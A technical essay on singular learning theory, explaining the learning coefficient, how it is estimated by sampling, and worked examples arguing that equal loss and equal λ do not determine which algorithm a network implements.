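# Why networks with equal learning coefficients can implement different algorithms

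## What the learning coefficient measures, and when two algorithms count as different

The learning coefficient (λ) measures how much room the weights of a trained neural network have to move before the network performs worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe and his students have developed over about two decades. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers use λ to measure a model's complexity, or effective dimension. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) surveys work on networks of up to 100 million parameters in which shifts in λ during training coincide with changes in the network's behaviour.

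Suppose that two networks have the same architecture, reach the same loss on the same task, and have the same learning coefficient λ. Then the volume of nearly optimal weights around each network shrinks at the same rate as the allowed excess loss decreases. Whether we can also infer anything about the steps each network takes from input to output depends on what λ leaves out and on what counts as a different algorithm.

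### The volume law

The loss L(w) is the average penalty for wrong predictions when the network has weights w. In singular learning theory the penalty is the negative log-likelihood, which includes the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy. A solution w* is a setting of the weights that locally minimizes the loss. Degeneracy is the freedom to change the weights near a solution with little or no change in loss.

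Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's outputs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, calls these symmetries boring because every solution has them. He says the theory is interesting because different kinds of solution also have different kinds of degeneracy.

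To measure degeneracy, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near w* whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε goes to zero, this volume follows a law that Watanabe discovered and that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

Here λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a positive integer, and c is a constant. Both λ and m are defined for a single solution. Watanabe's original, global coefficient is the smallest λ among all the solutions with the lowest loss.

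For example, when the loss is w1² + w2², the weights with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The exponent of ε in the area is 1, so λ = 1.

The loss w1²w2⁴ is zero along both axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is below ε when |w1| is below √ε/w2². If |w2| is less than ε^(1/4), this bound exceeds 1, so every w1 in the square qualifies. For larger |w2|, the range of qualifying w1 narrows in proportion to 1/w2². Together, the two parts have an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the disc has an area of about 0.00000003 and the cross-shaped region has an area of about 0.08. Dividing ε by 16 also divides the disc's area by 16, but only roughly halves the area of the cross.

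In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and every small change to the weights changes the predictions to first order. Near a solution, the loss is therefore a sum of d squares in suitable coordinates, one for each of the d weights. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose d axes have lengths proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2, half the parameter count.

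A model is singular if it breaks either condition, and its λ is then at most d/2. This is because a smooth loss has zero slope at a minimum, so near w* it rises no faster than a constant times the squared distance from w*. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε, so its volume cannot shrink faster than ε^(d/2).

Murfet gives the example of a loss with ten weights that looks like a sum of only eight squares, so two weights are free and λ is 8/2 = 4. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, accordingly read 2λ as the effective dimension of a solution. Sometimes symmetry accounts for the whole reduction from the number of parameters to the effective dimension. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*,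 finds a class of points in polynomial networks where λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetry group. But the cross-shaped example has an effective dimension of one half, which cannot be explained by counting free directions.

The general method is to change coordinates so that the loss becomes a product of even powers, u1^(2k1)·…·ud^(2kd). The change of coordinates contributes a volume factor u1^(h1)·…·ud^(hd). Each coordinate has a ratio (h+1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that share it. The loss w1²w2⁴ is already in this form, with every h equal to zero. Its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. For w1²w2², both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the area within the square is 4√ε·(1 + ½log(1/ε)). The loss w1² has the same λ, but its area on the same square is 4√ε. Only the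 logarithm in the volume law distinguishes w1²w2², whose minima form a cross, from w1², whose minima form a line.

Suitable coordinates always exist but are hard to find. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the model families for which mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients, including mixture models, three-layer perceptrons, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them.

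The loss geometry of a solution is the full shape of the loss function in a small neighbourhood of it, and λ and m are two summaries of that shape. Ordinary curvature affects the constant c but not λ or m. The loss w1² + 100w2² has the same λ and m as w1² + w2², though the region where it falls below a given threshold has a tenth of the area. Ignoring c is reasonable because Lau and colleagues prove that λ and m stay the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, while c does not, so c partly depends on how the model is parametrised. Changing the distribution of inputs changes the loss function, and so may change λ at the same weights.

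### Which solution the posterior favours

A Bayesian learner holds a posterior, which is a probability distribution over all weights given the n examples seen so far. The share of the posterior near a solution increases with the integral of e^(−nL) over the neighbourhood, weighted by the prior. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so lower free energy means a larger share.

The volume law leads to F almost directly. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute next to nothing, because the exponential crushes them. What remains is roughly e^(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is c·n^(−λ)·(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives

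F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

where L is the loss at the solution. The first two terms do most of the work, and the formula usually appears as F = nL + λ log n.

With enough data, the loss term always outweighs the λ term, because n grows faster than log n. Before that point, a more degenerate solution, with lower λ, can hold most of the posterior despite its higher loss. Suppose solution A has λ = 5, solution B has λ = 4, and A's loss is lower by 0.01. Ignoring smaller terms, B has the larger share until 0.01n exceeds log n, at about 650 examples, after which A does. If the two losses are equal, λ determines which solution has the larger share. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the log odds between two equal-loss solutions as the difference in λ times log n. At 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 therefore means odds of roughly 10,000 to 1 in favor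 of the solution with lower λ, up to a factor that grows much more slowly.

When both the loss and λ are equal, these terms cancel. The odds then depend on m, through a power of log n, and on constants such as c and the prior. A Bayesian learner therefore gives the two solutions similar weight, but the formula does not show whether they compute in the same way.

In practice, networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the slope of the loss on small random batches of data and does not sample from a posterior. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and posterior sampling a hypothesis with some evidence. Cullen and colleagues likewise distinguish which solution has the larger share of the posterior from when SGD moves between solutions.

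### Estimating λ by sampling

For most networks nobody can compute λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by shaking the weights and seeing how far the loss rises. The procedure starts at the solution w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push down the slope of the loss on a random batch, a pull back towards w*, and a dose of random noise. (The method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.) One throws away the early steps, during which the loss is still climbing, averages the loss over the rest, subtracts the loss at w*, and multiplies by nβ:

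estimate of λ = nβ·(average loss under noise − loss at w*)

The number β is an inverse temperature: the smaller it is, the further the noise carries the weights.

The rescaling works for the same reason that λ appears in the free energy. Without the pull, the sampler visits weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβ·rise in loss), and the sum of those terms falls off like (nβ)^(−λ) as nβ grows. The average rise in loss is therefore about λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. A direction in which the loss rises as ½hw² contributes exactly 1/2, whatever the curvature h. A direction in which it rises as w⁴ contributes 1/4, and a perfectly flat direction contributes 0.

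The pull towards w*, with strength γ, keeps the sampler from moving to another solution, but it also makes shallow directions count for less. In the quadratic case, a direction's contribution becomes ½·nβh/(nβh + γ). A steep direction still counts for nearly 1/2. A direction with nβh equal to γ counts for only 1/4, although it would count for 1/2 in the exact theory. The estimate therefore depends on the scale of measurement, which β and γ set.

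In the experience of Lau and colleagues, the step size is the setting that matters most. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out in the time available and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes numerically unstable, and the estimate comes out high or fails outright. The theoretically recommended temperature setting is β = 1/log n, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers often pick other values because the sampler behaves better with them. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a common routine of sweeping over step sizes and temperatures to find a range where the estimate no longer changes with the step size. The values chosen there were nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, whereas Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for their deep linear networks.

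Estimates of the learning coefficient λ can be checked on deep linear networks, where the exact value is available. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on a harder version of this check. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Plain SGLD also gave consistently low values at the most degenerate solutions. On a small language model, where no exact value is available, it could return plausible but inaccurate numbers without warning. A variant that rescales the steps for each weight (RMSProp preconditioning) was more stable, and its failures were obvious when the step size was too large. No theorem yet guarantees that any of these samplers converges for loss functions as degenerate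 as those of neural networks.

For ordinary networks, then, "equal λ" means that the estimates agree within error when made with the same step size, temperature and localisation. In their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues keep the sampler's settings fixed within each comparison and rely only on relative values.

### Function, algorithm and weights

Two networks can differ in their function, in their algorithm, or only in the arrangement of their weights.

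Two networks with equal loss can compute different functions, or maps from inputs to outputs, because the loss covers only the inputs in the data. Wang and Murfet study small transformers that classify whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network that checks nesting and one that only compares the two counts both classify every training string correctly, but they disagree on the strings left out.

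The most superficial difference between two networks is how their weights are arranged. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, gives a new point in weight space but the same computation. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Both are smooth, invertible changes of coordinates that preserve the loss, so they leave λ unchanged.

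Other differences between weights do affect λ, even when the function stays the same. Every deep linear network that solves a given regression task computes the same matrix product, but Hitchcock and Hoogland construct solutions to the same task, within the same architecture, that have different values of λ. Because the function alone does not determine λ, the coefficient could carry some information about how the network computes.

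An algorithm is the sequence of intermediate quantities by which a network gets from input to output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether a list of n numbers is a permutation of 1 to n. For n = 3, the list 3, 1, 2 passes and the list 1, 2, 2 fails. One procedure sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3. Another checks for duplicates, since a list of n numbers from 1 to n with no repeats must contain each of them once. The two procedures always give the same answer, but only the first produces a sorted list along the way. In modular addition, the task researchers have studied most closely, the two proposed algorithms are Clock and Pizza, which combine points on a circle in different ways.

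Researchers find out which procedure a network uses by intervening on its internal states. For example, they can run a network on 3, 1, 2 and store the state that supposedly holds the last entry of the sorted list, which is 3. They then run the network on 1, 2, 2 and replace the corresponding state with the stored one. If the network sorts, its sorted list is now 1, 2, 3, which matches the list it checks against, so it should wrongly accept 1, 2, 2. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores a proposed algorithm by the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) states the formal condition behind the score, which is that a map must translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, cover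 every state of the algorithm, and make interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other.

Two networks that compute the same function use different algorithms if they compute it through different intermediate quantities and if interventions on those quantities confirm that the outputs depend on them. Activations that look different are not enough evidence, because a network can contain a quantity that doesn't affect its output.

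The result of the test depends on two choices. The first is the level of detail. Two ways of sorting count as one algorithm if the sorted list is the only intermediate quantity of interest, but as two if the order of the comparisons matters. Sun and Toneva argue that the notion of "the same algorithm" breaks down unless a level is chosen, and they cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that the relation between algorithms and circuits (the parts of a network that perform the computation) is many-to-many. The second choice is which maps to allow between network states and algorithm states. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses rotations because a single concept often occupies several neurons at once. An unrestricted map could carry out the computation itself, so a match would be weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

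In simple cases, measurements still support the distinction. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers for lists of ten numbers, four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each without changing its procedure. All were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how interchangeable the procedures' internal representations were, on a scale where values near 1 mean that two procedures cannot be told apart by their representations alone. Pairs of different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average, and sorting against counting scored 0.01. Hand-built programs for a toy task are an easy test, and the graded scores suggest that "different algorithm" is partly a matter of degree.

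There are three main views of what equal loss and equal λ imply for networks that differ in this sense. The first is that λ is too coarse to identify an algorithm, because loss functions with different shapes and networks that compute differently can have the same exponent. The second is that the loss geometry as a whole identifies the algorithm, even if λ alone may not. Wang and Murfet start from a hypothesis of this kind, that the posterior near a solution encodes the network's internal structure. The third is that λ already measures the complexity that matters for learning, whichever algorithm the network uses.

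## The case that one number cannot identify an algorithm

Small examples show that the learning coefficient λ is too coarse to identify an algorithm. Three loss functions of two weights have the same λ, although the minima form a line in the first, a cross in the second and a single point in the third. A network with nine weights has two solutions that multiply numbers by different methods, yet the loss near each has the same shape up to a change of coordinates, so λ is the same at both.

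### Three shapes with λ = 1/2

Suppose a tiny model is learning to output zero. Its loss is the mean of its squared output, and its inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

The model w1·x has the loss w1². If the model also has a second weight, w2, that isn't connected to anything, w2 can take any value, so the minima form the line w1 = 0.

The model w1·w2·x is a deep linear network with one weight per layer, and its loss is w1²w2². The model outputs zero when either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross. At the centre, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, but changing both raises it. Elsewhere on the cross, one weight is nonzero, so the other must stay at zero to keep the loss at its minimum, and the loss has the same local shape as w1².

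The model w1²·x1 + w2²·x2 has the loss w1⁴ + w2⁴, which is zero only when both weights are zero, so neither weight is free. But both are only loosely constrained. Moving w1 from 0 to 0.1 raises this loss by 0.0001, while the same move raises the loss w1² by 0.01.

All three losses have λ = 1/2 at the origin. For the point, each of the two directions contributes 1/4. Within the square from −1 to 1, the weights with loss below a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁸ cover an area of about 0.00040 for the line, 0.0041 for the cross and 0.00037 for the point. The cross has about ten times the area of the others because its multiplicity m is 2. The line and the point have the same λ and m.

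The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, or Hessian, does separate these two, since at the minimum it has one nonzero eigenvalue for w1² and none for w1⁴ + w2⁴. Someone who saw only λ = 1/2 might conclude that the solution constrains exactly one weight. That is true for w1², whose minima form a line, but not for w1⁴ + w2⁴, whose only minimum is a point. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that this kind of counting agrees with λ only where the loss is locally a sum of quadratic terms, and mentions quartic directions and cross-shaped sets of minima as exceptions.

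A small change to the loss can also break ties of this kind. Adding 0.0001·(w1² + w2²) to the loss w1⁴ + w2⁴ changes λ from 1/2 to 1, because the quadratic terms dominate as the weights approach zero. This happens only once the weights are smaller than about 0.01 and the loss is near 10⁻⁸. At any larger loss tolerance, the volume of weights within that tolerance still shrinks as if λ were 1/2. A forum comment titled *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that the exact theory needs an exact singularity, and that its errors at finite data can be very large in networks with many weights.

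### Two ways to multiply

The three shapes show that λ discards information about the loss, but they don't show whether the loss contains information about the algorithm. In the next example, the coordinate-free shape of the loss contains nothing that distinguishes two algorithms. The example doesn't come from the literature, but a reader can check every step by hand.

A network has two inputs and three hidden units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, squares it, and passes the square on with an output weight:

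f(x) = v1(w1·x)² + v2(w2·x)² + v3(w3·x)²

Here each w is a pair of weights, so the network has nine weights in all. Its task is to output the product x1x2. Two solutions are:

A: f = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)²

B: f = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½x1² − ½x2²

Solution A uses two of the three units, and all three of thelteral third unit's weights are zero. Solution B uses all three units. For the inputs 3 and 2, A computes the squares 25 and 1 and outputs (25 − 1)/4 = 6. B computes the squares 25, 9 and 4 and outputs (25 − 9 − 4)/2 = 6.

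The two solutions respond differently to interventions. Suppose we run each network on 3 and 2, but replace the square in its second unit with the one that unit computes for 5 and 1. In A that square is 16, and the output becomes (25 − 16)/4 = 2.25. In B it is 25, and the output becomes (25 − 25 − 4)/2 = −2.

No map can translate A's squares into B's either. A computes the same squares for the inputs (3, 2) as for (2, 3), while B's second and third squares swap values, so A's squares don't determine which input was larger. B's squares can be translated into A's, because (x1 − x2)² equals 2x1² + 2x2² − (x1 + x2)². A test that allows arbitrary linear mixtures of units would therefore find A's method inside B, but not the reverse. B's output depends on x1² as a separate quantity, which A lacks.

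To find λ, note that every function this network can compute has the form of a multiple of x1², plus a multiple of x1x2, plus a multiple of x2². Three numbers fix the function. (They are the entries of a symmetric 2×2 matrix, with half the x1x2 coefficient in each off-diagonal position.) Let a, b and c be the errors in the coefficients of x1², x1x2 and x2². If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the mean squared error is

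L = 3a² + 2ac + 3c² + b² = 2(a + c)² + (a − c)² + b²

This is a sum of three squares, and it is zero only when all three errors are zero. Another input distribution would change the coefficients but not that conclusion, unless some nonzero quadratic function vanished on all the inputs.

At A, small weight changes can produce any small combination of the three errors:

- Changing v1 adds a multiple of (x1 + x2)² to the output.
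- Changing v2 adds a multiple of (x1 − x2)².
- Changing w1 from (1, 1) to (1 + δ, 1 − δ) adds ½δ(x1² − x2²), to first order in δ.

The first two functions differ by 4x1x2 and add up to 2(x1² + x2²). Combining that sum with x1² − x2² gives x1² and x2² separately. Linear combinations of these functions can therefore represent every symmetric 2×2 matrix.

At B, changing the three output weights is enough. This adds multiples of (x1 + x2)², x1² and x2², and subtracting the last two from the first leaves 2x1x2.

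By the implicit function theorem, a, b and c can therefore serve as three of the nine coordinates near each solution, and the other six do not affect the function. The loss near both A and B is a sum of three squares in these coordinates, so both solutions have λ = 3/2 and m = 1. A regular model with nine weights would have λ = 9/2.

A and B each have six free directions, even though A leaves a unit unused. A's are the three weights of the unused unit, a rescaling of each of the two active units (larger incoming weights, smaller output weight), and the number k in the identity (kx1 + x2/k)² − (kx1 − x2/k)² = 4x1x2. B uses all three units, so it has three rescalings. Its other three directions trade weight between units. One of these trades rotates the incoming weights of the second and third units together, which leaves x1² + x2² unchanged.

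One can even move from A to B without raising the loss. At A the third unit has an output weight of zero, so its incoming weights can move to (1, 1) with no effect. The first and third units now both compute (x1 + x2)². Raising the first unit's output weight from 1/4 to 1/2 while lowering the third's from 0 to −1/4 leaves the output unchanged, and the network now computes

½(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)² − ¼(x1 + x2)²

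The last two terms sum to −½(x1² + x2²), and rotating the incoming weights of both units together doesn't change that sum. After a 45-degree rotation, the two terms are −½x1² and −½x2², which is B up to a rescaling. λ stays at 3/2 along the whole route. A network that outputs a product needs at least two active units whose incoming weights point along different lines, and two such units are enough to reach all three coefficients.

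A and B are then two points in one valley, and a Bayesian learner would average over the whole valley rather than choose between them. This limits what the example shows about separate basins. But λ still doesn't identify the algorithm, because the algorithm changes along the valley while λ stays the same.

### The general argument

The same reasoning applies to any smooth model in which k numbers determine the function near a solution (k is 3 for the multiplying network). The map from weights to functions has full rank at the solution if small weight changes can, to first order, move those k numbers in every direction. The k numbers can then serve as coordinates for the weights near the solution, alongside d − k others that don't affect the function.

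If two solutions in the same architecture compute the same function, and the map has full rank at both, the loss is the same expression in the same k coordinates at each of them. If the loss also has ordinary quadratic curvature in those coordinates, it can be written as a sum of k squares, and λ = k/2. Because the expression is the same at both solutions, a smooth, invertible transformation carries the neighbourhood of one onto the neighbourhood of the other without changing the loss. Such transformations preserve λ and m, as well as the rank of the Hessian, the dimension of the set of minima, and anything else defined without singling out particular coordinates, so no measure of this kind can distinguish the two solutions.

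The map preserves each network's function as well as its loss. Changing the loss, or computing it on a chosen subset of the inputs, therefore doesn't help distinguish the algorithms.

Regular models are the extreme case, with k equal to d. Their λ is always d/2, so it cannot distinguish one minimum from another, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

Quantities that depend on the coordinates can differ between A and B. With standard normal inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are 36, 18 and 2 at A and about 49, 12 and 7 at B. This difference changes the constant c in the volume law. It could also slightly shift a sampled estimate of λ, because the pull towards the solution makes shallow directions count for less. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes estimating local volume directly instead of its exponent, and that estimate could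 also differ between A and B. But doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its output weight by four changes the eigenvalues too, and this would not normally count as a new algorithm. A difference in curvature or volume is therefore hard to interpret without first separating the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the weights' scale.

The argument fails where the rank drops. Suppose a network with only two squaring units learns to output x1². The first unit computes x1², and the second has an output weight of zero. If the second unit's incoming weights are (0, 1), it computes x2². A small change in its output weight would add a small multiple of x2² to the output, so the map has full rank and λ = 3/2.

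If the second unit's incoming weights are (0, 0) instead, no weight change adds x2² to the output at first order. In suitable coordinates the loss behaves like a² + b² + v²y⁴, where a and b are the errors in the coefficients of x1² and x1x2, v is the second unit's output weight, and y is, to first order, its incoming weight from x2. The first two terms each contribute 1/2 to λ. The last term has the same form as w1²w2⁴, so it contributes 1/4, and the total is λ = 5/4.

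In both versions, only the first unit contributes to the output, so changing the second unit's square would have no effect on it. They run the same algorithm by the interventional standard, yet their λ values are 3/2 and 5/4. So checking whether two networks have equal learning coefficients can't prove whether they run the same algorithm.

Where the rank drops, counting squares no longer gives λ. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) extends the d/2 formula to certain models whose Fisher information matrix (which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the predictions) has a rank between 0 and d. It also gives an upper bound on λ for three-layer networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) notes that this bound is far from the known value in some cases, and derives another for a class of singular solutions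 that includes some networks with polynomial activations. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* studies an extreme case, stacks of squaring layers at the point where every weight is zero. With two or more layers, small weight changes at that point have no first-order effect on the predictions, so the rank is 0.

Lau and colleagues state that the loss of a neural network is not locally quadratic near its minima. If they are right, few trained networks satisfy the full-rank condition as A and B do, and the local shape of the loss may differ between algorithms, though it doesn't have to. The equality between the learning coefficients of A and B is less sensitive to small changes in the target than the equality among those of the three shapes. If the target were x1x2 + 0.01x1², there would be solutions close to A and B, and both would still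 have λ = 3/2, because a small perturbation preserves full rank.

### A pair from the toy model of superposition

Mathematicians had already found a tie of this sort in a network that people train. Chen, Lau and colleagues studied a small network that compresses six input features into two hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them, in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023). Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Only one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network assigns each feature a two-dimensional vector, which it uses for both encoding and decoding, and a bias, which it adds to the feature's output before applying a ReLU.

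Many of the solutions are regular polygons. In the configuration called 6, the arrows point to the corners of a hexagon, and all the biases are about −0.62. The network represents every feature, but neighbouring features interfere with each other. When one feature is at full strength, the outputs for its two neighbours are about 0.25 when they should be zero.

In the configuration called 5+, five arrows form a pentagon and the sixth has length zero. The sixth feature's bias is 1/12, so the network outputs 1/12 for that feature whatever the input. This is the feature's average value, since it is active one time in six with an average strength of one half. In the plain configuration 5, the sixth feature's bias is negative and the network always outputs zero for it.

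| Configuration | Treatment of the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always outputs zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | Always outputs the average, 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6 | Represents it with its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Chen and colleagues explain the coefficients by counting free directions, in which the weights can change without changing the loss. The network has 18 weights: two for each of the six arrows, plus six biases. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so every configuration has at least one free direction. In 5, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which makes four free directions and λ = 14/2 = 7. In 5+, the sixth arrow must be zero and its bias must be 1/12. In 6, the sixth arrow must complete the hexagon and its bias must match the others. Both configurations fix these three weights, leaving rotation as the only free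 direction, so both have λ = 17/2. The coefficient depends on how many weights a solution fixes, not on whether those weights represent the sixth feature.

Chen and colleagues also show that, apart from the rotation, the loss near each configuration is a sum of 17 squares. So the rise in loss above the minimum has the same local shape at 5+ and 6 after a change of coordinates, just as it does at A and B.

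This pair makes a weaker case than the multiplying network, because 5+ and 6 compute different functions and have different losses. The loss and λ together are enough to tell them apart. A Bayesian learner favours 6 for its lower loss. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at 1,000 examples, they found mostly hexagons, some plain pentagons, and only a few 5+ configurations.

In the same samples, λ plays the role the theory gives it. At 1,000 examples, the plain pentagon's higher loss raises its free energy by about 6.9 relative to 5+, but its lower λ reduces it by about 10.4, so the formula correctly ranks the plain pentagon ahead of 5+.

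### What the proponents of λ claim

The obvious reply is that nobody claimed λ could identify an algorithm, and the published claims are indeed about complexity. Lau and colleagues describe λ as how much information is needed to push a particular model towards one solution and away from others. They want a complexity measure to give equal values to models that are essentially the same, but they don't claim that models with equal values are essentially the same.

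This information-based interpretation can be made exact. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) restates a definition of λ based on how much the volume of good weights shrinks when the allowed excess loss halves. At both A and B, halving a small allowed excess loss requires another 1.5 bits of precision in the weights. This number is a property of the solution, but it doesn't specify what the bits encode.

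Differences in λ can still be informative when networks have the same training loss. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values, and most runs reached a training loss of zero. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were associated with lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on test images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, also notes that λ can differ between models with similar training losses.

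Some proponents make a stronger claim than the one about training settings and connect λ to algorithms directly. The forum comment *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT* reports that in a project on modular addition, λ captured the complexity of both memorizing and generalizing algorithms with very good precision. This claim still concerns how complex an algorithm is, and two different algorithms can be equally complex.

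The reply therefore answers the charge that proponents confuse complexity with identity, but two inferences that a researcher might make from λ are still invalid. The first is that if the loss and λ both stay constant during part of training, the network's computation has stayed the same. On the route from A to B, both are constant while the network switches from one method of multiplication to another. Researchers can use changes in λ to find stages of training to examine, but they can't conclude from a constant λ that the computation didn't change.

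The other inference starts from the hypothesis that the loss geometry as a whole identifies the algorithm, even if λ alone doesn't. If "geometry" means the features that stay the same under every smooth change of coordinates, the multiplying network is a counterexample. To cover this network, the hypothesis has to use some further fact about the weights, such as which of them belong to the same unit. Restricted learning coefficients use such facts, since they let some weights vary and hold the rest fixed.

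## The case that the shape of the loss records the algorithm

The tie in the multiplying network depended on the full-rank condition. When that condition fails, λ can depend on how a network implements its function. The simplest example has only two weights.

### Two ways to switch off a unit

Consider a squaring unit with one input x, an incoming weight w and an output weight v. It outputs v·w²·x², and its task is to output zero. If x is a standard normal variable, the mean squared error is 3v²w⁴, which is zero when either weight is zero. With v = 0 and w = 1, the unit computes x² and the output weight multiplies it by zero, whereas with w = 0 and v = 1, the unit itself computes zero for every input.

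Near the first solution, w is close to 1 and the loss is approximately 3v², so λ = 1/2. Near the second, v is close to 1 and the loss is approximately 3w⁴, so λ = 1/4. Moving v from 0 to 0.1 at the first solution raises the loss by 0.03, while moving w from 0 to 0.1 at the second raises it by 0.0003.

A Bayesian learner therefore gives more weight to the second solution. Both solutions have zero loss, so the difference of 1/4 in λ gives odds of n^(1/4) in its favor after n examples, up to a constant factor. That is about 10 to 1 at 10,000 examples and 100 to 1 at 100 million.

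The two solutions differ only slightly as algorithms. If we set the unit's value to 5 by hand, the second network outputs 5 and the first still outputs 0. But an interchange intervention can only insert values that the unit computes for other inputs, and in the second network these are all zero. Neither network's output changes, so the two count as the same algorithm under the usual test, even though their λ differs.

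### Programs as points in a continuous space

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, make the most detailed argument that the loss geometry reflects the algorithm. They study Turing machines, whose algorithms are explicit. A Turing machine moves a head along a tape of symbols, following a table of rules. Each rule gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for one combination of the current state and the symbol under the head.

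A rule table is discrete, so it can't be changed slightly and has no volume around it. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) solved this by replacing each entry with a probability distribution over entries. A universal machine, which can run any table written on its description tape, samples each entry afresh every time it reads it. These noisy codes form a continuous space. The ordinary programs are its corners, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value. A machine with three symbols and two states has six rules. Each rule has two free probabilities for the symbol, one for the state and two for the direction, so the space has 30 dimensions.

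The machine has to accept or reject each input after a fixed number of steps. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the right answers, with a little randomness mixed in so that the logarithm stays finite. Murfet and Troiani show that, near a correct program, the rise in loss is within constant factors of a simpler function:

H(w) = the average over inputs x of (the probability of a wrong answer on x)²

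Constant factors don't affect λ, so they can study H instead.

Murfet and Troiani use "error syndrome", a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, to mean a record of which reads went wrong during one run. For a particular misread i, such as reading "reject" where the table has "accept", the influence function g_i(x) is the number of syndromes that contain this misread exactly once, contain no other error, and lead to a wrong answer on x. If the universal machine reads the entry several times during a run, a misread on each occasion is a separate syndrome.

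Let w_i be the probability of misread i. When all these probabilities are small, the chance of a wrong answer on x is about the sum of w_i·g_i(x), because runs with two or more errors are much rarer. Squaring this sum and averaging over the inputs gives

H(w) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j w_i·w_j·(average of g_i(x)·g_j(x))

Each entry of the Hessian of H is therefore twice the average of g_i·g_j. The g_i are counts, so they can't be negative, and the average for two misreads is zero exactly when there is no input on which each misread alone can cause a wrong answer. The higher-order terms of H likewise depend on syndromes with several errors.

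This formula also shows when a program is degenerate. H has a flat direction, to second order, if some weighted combination of the influence functions is zero on every input. If no such combination exists, each entry in the table affects the answers in a way that the other entries cannot reproduce, so the loss curves in all d directions and λ = d/2. Murfet and Troiani claim that typical programs are far from this case and that the pattern of overlaps between influence functions reflects how a program works.

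### Control flow and a machine that looks for an A

The simplest illustration is a program that sorts its inputs into two groups and applies a separate set of rules to each. A misread in the rules for the first group cannot affect an input in the second. The product g_i·g_j is therefore zero on every input when i and j are entries from different sets, which gives the Hessian a block of zeros. Products between entries in the sorting rules and entries in either set can still be nonzero.

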